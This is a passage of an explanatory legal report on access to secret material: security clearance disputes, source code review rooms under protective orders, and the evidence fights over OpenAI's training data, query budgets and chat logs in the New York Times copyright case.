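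The Court ruled that the board had no such power. A clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might reveal secrets, perhaps under pressure, and the Court thought that an outside body without security expertise could not sensibly second-guess it. The Court also described the president's constitutional authority over classified information in general terms. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a Law Library of Congress study, objects that this went beyond the original issue of what Congress had intended in a statute. Executive officials have since cited the case to claim almost unchecked power over secrets.

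Lower courts have had to decide how far the rule goes. The table shows four appellate rulings. The first three are from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Ruling | What the person complained about | Could the court consider it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Greenberg* (1993) | Questions on a clearance form that allegedly violated constitutional rights | Yes |
| *Rattigan* (2012) | An FBI employee's knowingly false report that prompted a security review | Yes |
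| *Lee* (2024) | Revocation allegedly based on race, national origin and speech | No |
| Seventh Circuit (2026) | Delay allegedly in retaliation for disability complaints | No |

The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests. Katsas's opinion in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* held that *Egan* barred Lee's constitutional claims as well as his claim under civil rights law. The court left room for Congress to change this, because it reasoned in part that judges had no workable standards for reviewing clearance decisions unless Congress restricted the executive's discretion.

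On April 23, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that *Egan* does not remove a court's jurisdiction, its basic power to hear a type of case (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026). The man who brought the case had applied for a job at the Department of Homeland Security. He still lost, because deciding his claim would have required the court to examine why the government delayed his clearance, and *Egan* did not allow that (Bloomberg Law, *Case*, 2026).

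### Lawyers who lost their clearances

In 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against four large law firms, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, because of lawyers they had hired and cases they had taken. The orders suspended the security clearances of the firms' employees, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*. WilmerHale lawyers had represented the prisoners in the *Boumediene* case, and lawyers cannot do that kind of work without clearances.

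All four firms sued, and four different judges in Washington blocked the orders. One of them, Judge Leon, had decided the prisoners' case in 2008. He granted only part of WilmerHale's request, according to the Department of Justice's appeal brief (2026). Paul Weiss instead promised $40 million in free legal work for causes that the administration supported, and Trump withdrew his order against it. Several other firms settled before he issued one, so the threat could influence lawyers who never went to court over it.

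Mark Zaid's case is more directly about clearances. Zaid, a lawyer who represents government employees and whistleblowers in national security cases, had held a clearance for more than two decades. In 2019 he represented an intelligence official whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led the House to impeach the president. In March 2025 Trump put Zaid on a list of people who were to lose access to classified information. Agencies carried out the order without investigating him or letting him respond. They also refused to let him read a whistleblower complaint that he had helped his client file, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025).

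On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to stop enforcing the president's memorandum against Zaid while the case continued. Relying on *Greenberg*, he reasoned that courts can't review the reasons for a clearance decision but can review the method the government uses to reach it. Zaid complained that nobody in the government had judged whether he was trustworthy before taking his clearance away, and he did not ask the court to make that judgment. The memorandum referred only to the "national interest" and did not mention national security.

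Ali then found that Zaid would probably win on three grounds. On the evidence so far, the government had punished him for representing clients against it, which violated his freedom of speech. It had damaged his career and reputation without a fair procedure. It had also interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer. Ali also pointed out that in *Egan* itself, the government had accepted that the board could check whether an agency followed its own procedures.

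The ruling gives other lawyers limited protection. It faults the government for skipping an individual review, so an agency could conduct one and reach the same result. If a lawyer then claimed the motive was retaliation, the government could cite *Lee* and argue that courts may not examine the motive. The government restored Zaid's clearance while it appealed, but left open whether agencies could revoke it again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*.

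According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*, the government called Ali's decision an "extraordinary order" that overrode the president's judgment on national security. The government's argument has some force. *Lee* barred a free speech claim too, and the president has ultimate authority over the agencies whose expertise *Egan* protected. A rule that binds a security officer but not the president would be odd, but it would also be odd to treat a two-line order as an expert assessment. The *Amicus Brief* supporting Zaid from the Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, argues that revoking clearances in retaliation would discourage lawyers from taking politically sensitive cases and make it harder for clients to find a lawyer.

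In March 2026 the government told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals in the law firm cases, then reversed itself the next day without explanation. On May 14 the same three judges heard those cases and Zaid's. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. Abhishek Kambli, arguing for the government, agreed that courts could not review such an order, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. He suggested impeachment, elections and legislation by Congress as remedies.

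Kambli said courts would have no authority to act if a president revoked a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or because the person refused to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026). Paul Clement, arguing for the firms, said lawyers can't represent clients properly while they fear reprisals (Associated Press, *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them*, 2026).

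Much of the argument in Zaid's appeal was about whether courts could consider the case. According to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*, his lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said that in earlier cases agencies had begun an assessment, while here the president had announced the result and told agencies to carry it out. That distinction would let the court rule for Zaid without overturning *Lee*.

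If the government wins, it could remove a cleared lawyer from a case against it, and a judge could not ask why. An expert who needed a clearance to test a restricted AI model for a court or committee could likewise lose that clearance after reporting something that embarrassed the White House, and her only protection would be political.

The D.C. Circuit had apparently not ruled by November 19, 2026. That day, Clement said he could imagine the administration taking the law firm cases to the Supreme Court, particularly if the appeals judges were divided (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

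## Source code under protective orders

When companies sue each other over software, one side's experts often need to read the other's source code, the text programmers write to create a program. The owner must show a trade secret to people its competitor is paying. American courts handle this with protective orders and review rooms, without requiring security clearances. The owner can object to a particular expert, but a judge has the final say and can penalize a side that breaks the rules. Experts complain that the rooms can prevent them from doing good work.

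### The model order in California

The federal court for the Northern District of California, which includes Silicon Valley, publishes a model protective order that governs its patent cases unless a judge enters a different one. Bob Zeidman, an expert witness who criticizes the model order in IPWatchdog's *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* (2026), says it has become a de facto standard for software cases around the country.

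Suppose a small mapping company claims that a phone maker's navigation app infringes its patent, and asks to see the app's code. Under the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, the phone maker first labels the code. The strictest labels are for material whose disclosure "would create a substantial risk of serious harm" that milder limits could not prevent, and the order forbids "mass, indiscriminate, or routinized" labeling. The mapping company can challenge a label in writing, and the two sides must begin discussing it by voice within 14 days. If they can't agree, the phone maker has at most 21 days from the challenge to ask the judge to keep the label, and it must prove that the code qualifies. If it misses the deadline, it loses the label.

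The source code label keeps the code from the mapping company's own employees, including its in-house lawyers. Its outside lawyers and experts may see the code, but an expert cannot be a past or current employee of either company or of a competitor. Before an expert sees anything, the mapping company must give the phone maker her name, city, résumé and current employer. It must also list everyone who has paid her for work in her field over the past five years, and every case in which she has testified in that time. The phone maker has 14 days to object in writing, with detailed reasons. If it objects, the two sides have seven days to confer, after which the mapping company can ask the judge to approve her.

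At that point the phone maker must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the mapping company's need to show her the code. This is nearly the reverse of the clearance system, where courts generally defer to the agency. The process can also be much faster, taking about three weeks plus however long the judge needs. But the phone maker checks only a résumé and a list of clients, much less than a clearance investigation covers. The phone maker also learns who is helping its opponent. An optional version of the rule lets the mapping company keep the expert's identity secret if she does not work for a competitor and is not expected to join one.

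The expert reads the code during business hours, normally at the office of the phone maker's lawyers. The code must be on "a secured computer in a secured room without Internet access," in a format she can search. She may not copy any of it onto a device. The phone maker can watch her, but "only to ensure that there is no unauthorized recording, copying, or transmission." Even with that limit, a lawyer who sees her spend two days on one folder will learn something about the case she is building.

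The model order sets no maximum number of printed pages. The mapping company may request paper copies of "limited portions" of the code that are "reasonably necessary" for court papers, expert reports, depositions (sworn interviews before trial) or the trial itself. It may not request them just to read the code elsewhere. The phone maker prints and numbers the pages. If the phone maker thinks a request is too large, the mapping company has to justify the request.

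The mapping company must keep the pages in a locked area, may not scan them, and must record who has inspected the code. An optional clause adds a paper log of the date and time of each inspection and the name of anyone who receives printed pages. The reviewing side keeps these records, whereas the host kept the logs in the CIA's room and the Justice Department's Epstein room.

Everyone who receives the code may use it only to pursue, defend or settle the case. That rule is hard to enforce when people use what they remember, so the model order includes an optional "prosecution bar" (in patent law, prosecution means applying for patents). A lawyer who had read the phone maker's unreleased code could reword the mapping company's pending patent application to cover it, perhaps without realizing where the idea came from, and the mapping company could then sue again. The bar forbids anyone who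 has seen highly confidential material to draft, amend or advise on patent claims on the same subject until two years after the case ends, so the phone maker doesn't have to prove what the lawyer remembered.

### Delaware's neutral host

The federal district court in Delaware applies its one-and-a-half-page *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* when the parties don't agree on their own terms. The owner puts one copy of the code on a password-protected computer and gives the computer to an independent escrow agent, who keeps it for both sides, and the two sides share the cost. If they can't agree on an agent, each proposes candidates and the court chooses.

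| | Northern District of California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the computer | Usually the office of the owner's lawyers | With the escrow agent |
| Who may read the code | Outside lawyers and approved experts, with no fixed number | Two outside lawyers and two experts |
| Owner's role during the review | May watch for copying | No access to the computer |
| Printing | Portions that are "reasonably necessary" | Only if the owner agrees or the court orders it |

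When a neutral party hosts the source code, the owner's lawyers no longer sit near the expert or see which days she comes and how long she stays. The owner also can't change or delete anything on the computer while the two sides are gathering evidence.

Delaware also requires the owner to list every file with its location and checksum, a short string calculated from the file's contents. The computer must include a tool for calculating checksums, so that a reviewer can check whether a file has changed. Altering even one line will almost certainly produce a different checksum. With such a list, the Senate staff at the CIA could have checked for missing documents every morning.

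The list cannot show that the owner supplied everything. If files may be missing, the court can require the owner to add the tools and instructions needed to rebuild the working program from the code. If an expert follows the instructions and the program will not build, that is good evidence that something is missing. An overseer examining an AI model would similarly worry that the developer had supplied a different version from the one it normally uses.

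Neutral hosting doesn't remove all of the owner's advantages. The owner supplies the computer, so the reviewers need some assurance that it doesn't secretly record their searches. Since Delaware bans printing without the owner's agreement or a court order, the experts generally have to reveal which passages they consider important. Andrew Schulman, who examines source code for lawsuits, describes the same problem with printing requests in an outline for a book, *Source Code & Software Patents*, and suggests that it encourages experts to wait until the last possible moment to print. A separate review team, like the one in the Guantánamo cases, would reduce this problem.

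The parties can also agree on where to keep the code. In the lawsuits over Toyota cars that allegedly accelerated on their own, the Central District of California's *Redacted stipulated protective order governing the exchange and handling of source code* (2011) put the code in a secure facility that both sides had accepted. Reviewers had to consent to monitoring. The published version blacks out most of the security rules, so the public can't tell what the monitors recorded or who received the records.

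### Disputes over computers, phones and pages

Parties often start from the model order and argue over changes. When EPL Holdings sued Apple for patent infringement, Apple wanted EPL's reviewers to use an encrypted computer that Apple provided, even for their own notes. It also wanted to ban phones and other recording devices, and promised to install a landline. The court approved both requests in May 2013, according to *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, a summary by the law firm K&L Gates. It refused to let EPL make electronic copies of the code but kept the model order's printing rules.

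The phone ban did little to hinder EPL, since a reviewer could still call a colleague. The rule on notes was riskier because a reviewer's notes show what she suspects, and encryption protects them from Apple only if Apple lacks the key.

In a patent case brought by FarStone Technology, Apple proposed that the court presume any source code printout of more than 30 pages excessive and cap the total at 250 pages or 10 percent of the code, whichever was greater. In June 2014 a judge in the Central District of California rejected both limits as arbitrary, according to K&L Gates' *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc*. He also refused to let Apple narrow "reasonably necessary" to "necessary."

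Four months later, Magistrate Judge Kandis Westmore (2014), in *OpenTV, Inc. et al v. Apple, Inc*, rejected a flat limit of 250 pages of source code and 25 consecutive pages from any one block. Apple had not yet produced any code, so nobody could know how much would matter. Apple warned that a standard without numbers would lead to "countless disputes." Westmore doubted this because parties routinely adopted the model order, which already had a procedure for resolving disputes.

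The two sides also disagreed about how many copies of the printed pages OpenTV could keep. Apple wanted three, while OpenTV wanted seven because its lawyers worked in three offices and would otherwise have no copies left for outside experts. Westmore limited copies to those that were "necessary" instead of adopting either number.

A page cap is easy to enforce, and it prevents an expert from taking home a large part of the program a little at a time. But if the cap is set before the review starts, she may reach it just as she finds the important passage. An overseer allowed a fixed number of questions to a restricted AI model would face the same risk. A standard based on need avoids that problem, though someone neutral has to be available to apply it.

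A model order also weakens the code owner's position in negotiations. In *Opperman v. Path* and related cases, the parties could not agree on rules for source code, so in January 2016 the court heard their arguments and adopted the California model. An owner that refuses every compromise may thus get the standard terms anyway. The CIA and the Senate committee had no such default terms.

### Can the experts do their work?

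In *Computer Software-Related Litigation* (2013), law professor Lydia Pallas Loren and Andy Johnson-Laird criticized what they called the "overly-protective order." The article covers rules that allow only handwritten notes, put proctors in the review room and forbid experts to study printed code outside that room. Schulman cites it as evidence that the restrictions were growing.

Rules in protective orders can hinder an expert's analysis of source code as well as slow it. A program may have thousands of files, and a line in one file often calls code in another. To find out what a feature does, the expert has to follow these connections, keep accurate notes of long names and reread earlier passages. If she wants to know whether a function comes from publicly available code, she may have to write its name on paper, walk down the hall to a computer with internet access and type it in. Some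 owners allow only the basic search tools that come with the operating system, and some may inspect or copy her notes.

The effect can be worse in a copyright case, where an expert has to compare two programs. Schulman complains that courts sometimes keep each side's code on a separate computer, which prevents the normal comparison. He thinks some owners want the review to be slow and expensive, or hope to see the reviewer's work. But he accepts that some restrictions are legitimate, because an opponent's engineers should not read the code and passages about passwords or encryption can be truly secret.

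Zeidman objects to the ban on internet access. He uses a tool that finds matching pieces of two programs and searches for them online to see whether they appear elsewhere. If both companies took a passage from the same free software, the match does not show that one copied the other. The tool sends the pieces to Google in alphabetical order over an encrypted connection, so an eavesdropper who broke the encryption would get only scrambled fragments. Zeidman says parties with weak cases use the ban to exclude the tool. In one case, he says, the opposing lawyers approved other software that could also go online and objected only to the program that compared code.

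Zeidman has a professional interest in using such tools, and he gives only his own side of that dispute. He also argues more broadly that an internet connection can't be inherently unreasonable, because companies already store their code on outside services such as GitHub. Companies can protect secrets online when they choose the service and control the accounts, but that doesn't show that they should trust a connection used by an opponent's expert. Still, the tool is useful, and the court could meet part of the need by putting a large collection of public code on the disconnected computer.

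AI may reduce the disadvantage of working offline. In a comment on Zeidman's article, Schulman described using a small AI model on a single graphics card to draft a chart comparing a patent's claims with public code. He was developing the software and acknowledged that the result was imperfect. A reviewer could run such a model in a disconnected room, but a restricted model hosted only on its developer's servers would be unavailable there unless the developer installed a copy.

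### The owners' reply

Owners argue that even one leak can do permanent harm. In *OpenTV*, Apple warned of "potentially devastating and irreparable competitive harm" and said that keeping its code confidential helped protect its products from hackers. It also claimed that the risk of a leak "increases exponentially with each copy that is made." This exaggerates the risk if each copy adds roughly the same amount, but seven copies in several offices are harder to protect than one copy in a locked room.

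Courts also worry that a rival will accidentally use what it learns. During a lawsuit, a company's in-house lawyer might read a competitor's plans and later have to advise her employer about the same technology. She would have to withhold useful advice or risk revealing the secret. Courts therefore look at what a lawyer does for the company and whether she takes part in its competitive decisions. Apple wanted to keep OpenTV's in-house lawyers from seeing any highly confidential material except financial and sales information. Judge Westmore refused because Apple had not shown what those lawyers did that made them a risk. The model order would still keep them from seeing the source code.

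Courts generally want more than speculation before they deny access to code, according to a law firm alert, *Managing source code discovery in patent and high tech intellectual property litigation* (Royka, 2025). That is a sensible starting point for a dispute between two companies, but an owner may not be able to identify a likely thief in advance. It is better to restrict who sees the code and how it is copied, as both courts' rules do, than to refuse access, which could leave the other side unable to prove its case.

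### Breaches and penalties

Bradford Technologies, which made software for property appraisers, accused a former programmer of copying its code. The two sides exchanged code on disks so that independent experts could compare the programs. According to Magistrate Judge Elizabeth Laporte (2013) in *Bradford Technologies, Inc. v. NCV et al*, Bradford's lawyer mailed the defendants' disks to the company's president, Jeffrey Bradford, who was supposed to take them to a possible expert. The envelope also held a letter with the password and a warning that nobody at the company was allowed to view the files. Jeffrey Bradford kept the disks for months, then spent two hours searching the code shortly before settlement talks.

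His company had to pay $96,939.27 in costs and fees. The defendants also accused it of using their code in a new product. Bradford denied this, and Laporte allowed further investigation before deciding on any other penalty. She noted that nothing could "un-ring the bell." A review room would have prevented this breach, because the lawyer would have had no disks to mail.

In a Delaware case, a plaintiff's legal team violated the protective order at least six times over almost a year, according to IP/DE (2021), a blog about intellectual property cases there. The team made an electronic copy of the code, left it on a network folder, apparently unencrypted, and sent it to two vendors that had not signed the order. It kept no log of copies, though the judge thought a log might have alerted senior lawyers sooner. Those lawyers waited ten days after discovering the problem to tell the defendant.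 The judge made the plaintiff return the code and pay legal fees, and barred it from using the code at trial. Losing the use of the code is a powerful penalty for a company that needs it to win, but would mean less to a congressional committee, which is not litigating.

A reviewer can also break the rules inside the room. In *Synopsys, Inc. v. Mentor Graphics Corporation* (Northern District of California, 2015), the protective order was worded nearly the same as the California model. A Synopsys reviewer typed 171 lines of Mentor's code into his notes, including 68 consecutive lines, and shared them with an expert in an online meeting. The court agreed that reviewers might need to write down small fragments, because they had to analyze the code in the room, but held that he had gone much too far. It reprimanded Synopsys's lawyers for failing to train and supervise him, made the company destroy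 notes with more than ten consecutive lines, and let Mentor withdraw his access.

Mentor had also asked the court to bar the expert from testifying about its confidential information. The judge refused because everyone who saw the lines had permission to read the code, and Mentor admitted that it would have printed them on request. She wrote that Mentor's motion "smacks of gamesmanship." An owner can exploit a real breach to damage its opponent's case, so it helps to have someone other than the owner decide the penalty.

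Expert reports can also leak confidential information. In Apple's patent dispute with Samsung, a junior lawyer failed to black out all the confidential license terms in an expert report. The court found a violation but declined to punish that mistake, which was inadvertent and caused little provable harm, according to the law firm Finnegan. A review room can't prevent this kind of error, because it happens when lawyers prepare a report for other readers.

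Laporte wrote that parties "almost universally" comply with protective orders, even when they have a lot to gain by cheating. IP/DE reported that lawyers are almost always scrupulous about source code. These are informed impressions, but neither source had a count of undetected breaches. Mentor discovered the copying only because its code appeared in an expert report and Mentor realized it had never printed those lines. In the Bradford case, the lawyer told the other side that his client had looked at the disks, and the company acknowledged the president's own search only later, when opposing penalties.

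## Inspecting OpenAI's data and models in the New York Times case

Judges have already applied review-room rules to AI developers. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest financial backer, for copying millions of articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. The Daily News and other publishers brought similar suits. The companies say the copying was fair use, a legal rule that allows some uses of a work without permission. The publishers' experts eventually searched both training data and user conversations on machines the companies controlled, but they spent two years arguing with OpenAI about what it could search.

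The publishers wanted three kinds of evidence. Training data would show which articles the companies had copied. Querying the models would show whether they could repeat an article nearly word for word, which the lawyers call "regurgitation." Output logs, the records of what users asked ChatGPT and what it answered, would show how often this happened in ordinary use. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence, and Judge Sidney Stein can review her rulings.

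### Microsoft's room

In March 2025 Microsoft and the publishers agreed on how experts could inspect Microsoft's training data, and Wang approved the terms in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025). The terms cover only data for post-training, in which developers refine a model already trained on a vast amount of text. Microsoft said it took no part in the other stages of training, and the publishers kept the right to dispute that.

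The protocol lets only people who may see material marked "attorneys' eyes only" inspect this data, for example to count the Times's articles in it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) limits this group mainly to outside lawyers and experts who have agreed in writing to obey the protective order. A party can also name up to five of its in-house lawyers, but not anyone who could use the material in business or journalistic decisions. A Times lawyer who helped choose which stories to run about Microsoft would not qualify. The parties made an exception for four named people at the Times, including its publisher and its chief executive, who could see Microsoft's documents at this level unless the documents concerned licensing deals.

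Susman Godfrey, which represents the Times, is one of the law firms whose security clearances President Trump suspended in 2025. The protocol requires no clearance, so the government could not use the suspension to keep the firm's lawyers out of Microsoft's room.

The Times must give Microsoft the expert's name five business days before her first visit. She shows photo identification, signs a log when she enters and leaves, and works in a room that Microsoft chooses, normally from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. As in an ordinary source code review, she uses a secured laptop and can't bring a phone or a storage drive. Training data is too large to read, so the expert depends on software to search it. She can ask Microsoft to install her own licensed programs if she supplies them a week ahead, and Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse. If given notice, Microsoft must also make a reasonable effort to keep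 the data available around the clock so that a long search can run overnight.

She types her notes on a separate computer. She may record file names and statistics in them, but may not copy the training data. For example, she could write that a search found 4,000 matches in a particular file, but could not include the text of a matching article. At the end of each day, under Microsoft's supervision, she can copy the notes to a drive and take them away.

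Microsoft may watch the inspector for copying, but only from outside the room. It must also provide a nearby room with internet access where nobody monitors her. Her privacy is weakest on the computers, where she may not encrypt her notes and the protocol does not specify whether Microsoft can record her searches. The notes keep whatever legal confidentiality they had, but that would not stop a technician from reading them.

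If the expert needs an excerpt for a report, she saves it, along with its file name and line numbers, in a folder called "Print Request". Microsoft then has seven business days to produce a numbered electronic copy or object that the request is excessive or unjustified. If it objects, the two sides have three business days to confer, after which the Times can ask the judge to decide. The Senate staff at the CIA did not have that option.

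### OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI's arrangement began six months earlier, at a hearing on September 12, 2024. The company told Wang that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. It offered a "sandbox," a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on laptops OpenAI provided. Wang ordered OpenAI to set it up.

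The fullest public account of how the sandbox worked comes from News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion asking the court to penalize OpenAI. The publishers had an incentive to describe it harshly. They say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, that OpenAI refused to install some software they had supplied in advance, and that it shut down searches they had started. The law firms representing the Times and the Daily News had no offices in San Francisco, so lawyers and experts repeatedly flew across the country. Microsoft's later protocol could have reduced some of these problems, since it set a standard for refusing software and was written with the expectation that searches would run for days.

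In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all of the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines (computers simulated in software). They said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and that OpenAI had recovered much of the data. But the original folders and file names were lost, they said, so the recovered data no longer showed where their articles had been used.

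OpenAI blames the Times in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It says the Times asked it to change a machine's setup, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. OpenAI also says that "no actual data was lost" and that the Times only had to run its searches again.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's training data survived, and the publishers lost the organization of their own work. A list of matching passages is much less useful if nobody knows which dataset each one came from. Repeating the searches could restore that information, but it would take more expert time in San Francisco. Whoever was at fault, the reviewers had left their results on a drive that OpenAI administered. Under Microsoft's rule, which allows statistics and file names to leave each evening, such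 an accident would do less damage.

After the loss, the two sides spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. The publishers say OpenAI produced its own training-data searches nine months after telling the court it couldn't perform them.

### What a query budget can hide

The publishers also wanted to query the models through OpenAI's API, which lets a program send thousands of prompts automatically. In September 2024 they reported an impasse over the cost. OpenAI reportedly wanted to cap the queries at $15,000 worth, at retail prices. The publishers estimated they needed $800,000 worth and objected that OpenAI's retail prices were not its actual costs. It is unclear what limit, if any, finally applied.

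OpenAI's proposed budget was less than 2 percent of what the publishers wanted. To illustrate the possible effect with invented figures, suppose that testing whether a model will repeat one article costs a dollar, because an expert has to try many prompts, and that the model can repeat one article in every 10,000. If the expert picked articles at random, she would expect to find about 80 examples with the publishers' $800,000. With OpenAI's $15,000, she would expect one or two, and would have about a 22 percent chance of finding none, or (1 − 1/10,000)^15,000.

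Both tests examine the same model, but the results would look very different to a jury. In January 2024 OpenAI had publicly called regurgitation "a rare bug." One example would seem to support that description, while 80 would look like a pattern. Even if all 15,000 attempts in the smaller test found nothing, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence only that the model repeats fewer than about one article in 5,000, which could still be 600 articles in an archive of three million.

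An expert with a small budget has reason to choose articles that many other websites have reprinted, which the model has probably seen more often, and to open each prompt with a long passage from the article. Both make the model more likely to reproduce the text. But the results would then be weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive copied text, so the developer could dismiss them more easily. OpenAI has already made this objection, accusing the Times of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation."

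OpenAI had a legitimate reason to want a limit. Queries use computing power that the company could sell, and a party that doesn't pay for them has little reason to limit their number. But a dollar cap also lets the developer control the number of tests, because the developer sets the price of each query. A judge could instead cap the number of queries and allow more if the first results justified it.

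### Preserving everyone's conversations

The logs recorded real users' conversations, so the publishers did not need to guess which prompts people would type. But according to the publishers, OpenAI kept logs in searchable form for only 30 days before deleting or compressing them. In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to preserve the logs. OpenAI replied that it could not identify the conversations that included the publishers' work.

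On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had asked to delete, including those of people who had never asked ChatGPT about the news. OpenAI appealed to Stein, who left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in* (2025) reported his reasoning that some users might want to delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights. That inference is weak for any one user, since people also delete conversations about their health or their marriages. But across hundreds of millions of users, deletions by even a small number of infringers could skew the evidence, and deleted logs can't be recovered.

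OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement the court approved the next month. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

The publishers say OpenAI never fully complied. According to their motion, OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May order, including some that the two sides had selected as evidence. Wang said in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had obeyed, but that is not a finding that it had disobeyed.

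### Twenty million conversations

In July 2025 the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million logs from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million instead, with names and other private information removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The publishers accepted this as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, proposing to search it and produce only the relevant conversations.

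That proposal would have protected more users, but it would have let OpenAI, the company accused of copying, choose the evidence. In a letter to Wang, News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext." Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She noted that OpenAI had paid to remove private information from the entire sample, which made little sense if it had never planned to hand the sample over.

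On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld the order and rejected the plan to let OpenAI run the search, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). He thought the smaller sample, the removal of private information and the existing protective order gave users enough protection. He also reasoned that people who had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI had a weaker privacy claim than people the government had wiretapped. The users were not parties to the case and had no lawyer in the dispute, so they had to rely on OpenAI to defend their privacy. OpenAI also had its own reasons for keeping the logs from the publishers.

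OpenAI says it provided the conversations under controls meant to keep the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant. It first produced them in December 2025, after using an AI tool to black out more than 19 billion items. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called it "mind boggling." She told OpenAI that it had made the data "unusable." The company supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their work.

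The publishers also dispute that the sample was still representative after OpenAI replaced about a tenth, by their count, of the conversations they had selected. OpenAI did so partly because it had deleted the originals and partly because of a processing error. The publishers say the replacements left too few cases in which ChatGPT had looked up an article online to answer a question. If that is right, even a careful search of the sample would undercount one of the main ways ChatGPT used their work. The estimate comes from the publishers' own expert, and the important figures are blacked out in the public version of the motion.

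### The other 88 million

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. They dated from before the company installed a filter to block regurgitation of books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs' age mattered because an expert who queried ChatGPT after the filter was installed would be testing the model and the filter together. If she got no copied text, she could not tell whether the model could not reproduce the articles or the filter had blocked them.

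In the same ruling, Wang found that Vincent Monaco, the engineer OpenAI chose to testify for it, "was not sufficiently or properly prepared." She also found that his answers and OpenAI's objections had frustrated a fair examination. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, quotes both findings in *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Wang postponed a decision on penalties over the logs, which the publishers had been requesting since at least January.

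The logs came from two collections, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. OpenAI had resisted producing the larger collection, arguing that it was unrepresentative, irrelevant and hugely burdensome to produce. Then, on May 18, the company told the publishers that the collection had been available on the training-data machine since April 2025.

The publishers reply that this "makes no sense," because OpenAI had spent months fighting a request for something it now claimed to have already supplied. They suggest that the company either had not known the collection was there or had hidden it. A large company can easily lose track of one dataset among thousands. In either case, the publishers' experts had had access to the evidence for a year without recognizing it. A file list like the one Delaware requires for source code would have helped only if it had described what each collection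 contained.

### The request for penalties

The publishers asked for sanctions on July 9, 2026, mainly alleging that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. In May 2025 Monaco had stated under oath that OpenAI would need to design a custom system to search its logs for particular content. The publishers say that when he testified again in April 2026, he admitted that the company had already built tools to search its training data and conversations for copied text. By June 2023 it had also collected the 78 million conversations and removed personal information from them. This work was part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe. The public version of the motion blacks out most of his testimony, so outsiders cannot check whether it supports the publishers' description.

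They want the court to do several things:

- forbid OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations as evidence;
- accept as fact that ChatGPT's logs show substantial and systematic use and repetition of the publishers' work, and forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise;
- tell the jury about these findings;
- make OpenAI pay legal and expert fees, including for time spent in the sandbox.

The request for fees depends on the claim about Project Giraffe. The trips to San Francisco were unnecessary if OpenAI could already search the training data in 2024, but some kind of inspection would have been necessary if the tools could not do what the publishers needed. The second request is much more ambitious, because it would settle a central question in the case without the evidence that would normally prove it. A judge can impose a similar penalty when the government withholds classified evidence from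 a criminal defendant.

OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case," according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The company cited the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent producing evidence. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that OpenAI also argued the publishers had mischaracterized events and sought sanctions over practices that are routine in large lawsuits.

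OpenAI's earlier statements may be partly defensible. It told the court that it could not search all its outputs for any training data, and a tool that works on 78 million prepared conversations might not work on tens of billions of compressed ones. But that does not explain why the company did not tell the publishers about the prepared collection during the months they spent negotiating over a smaller sample. Wang's finding about Monaco's first deposition makes the complaint more believable, although it does not establish that anyone lied.

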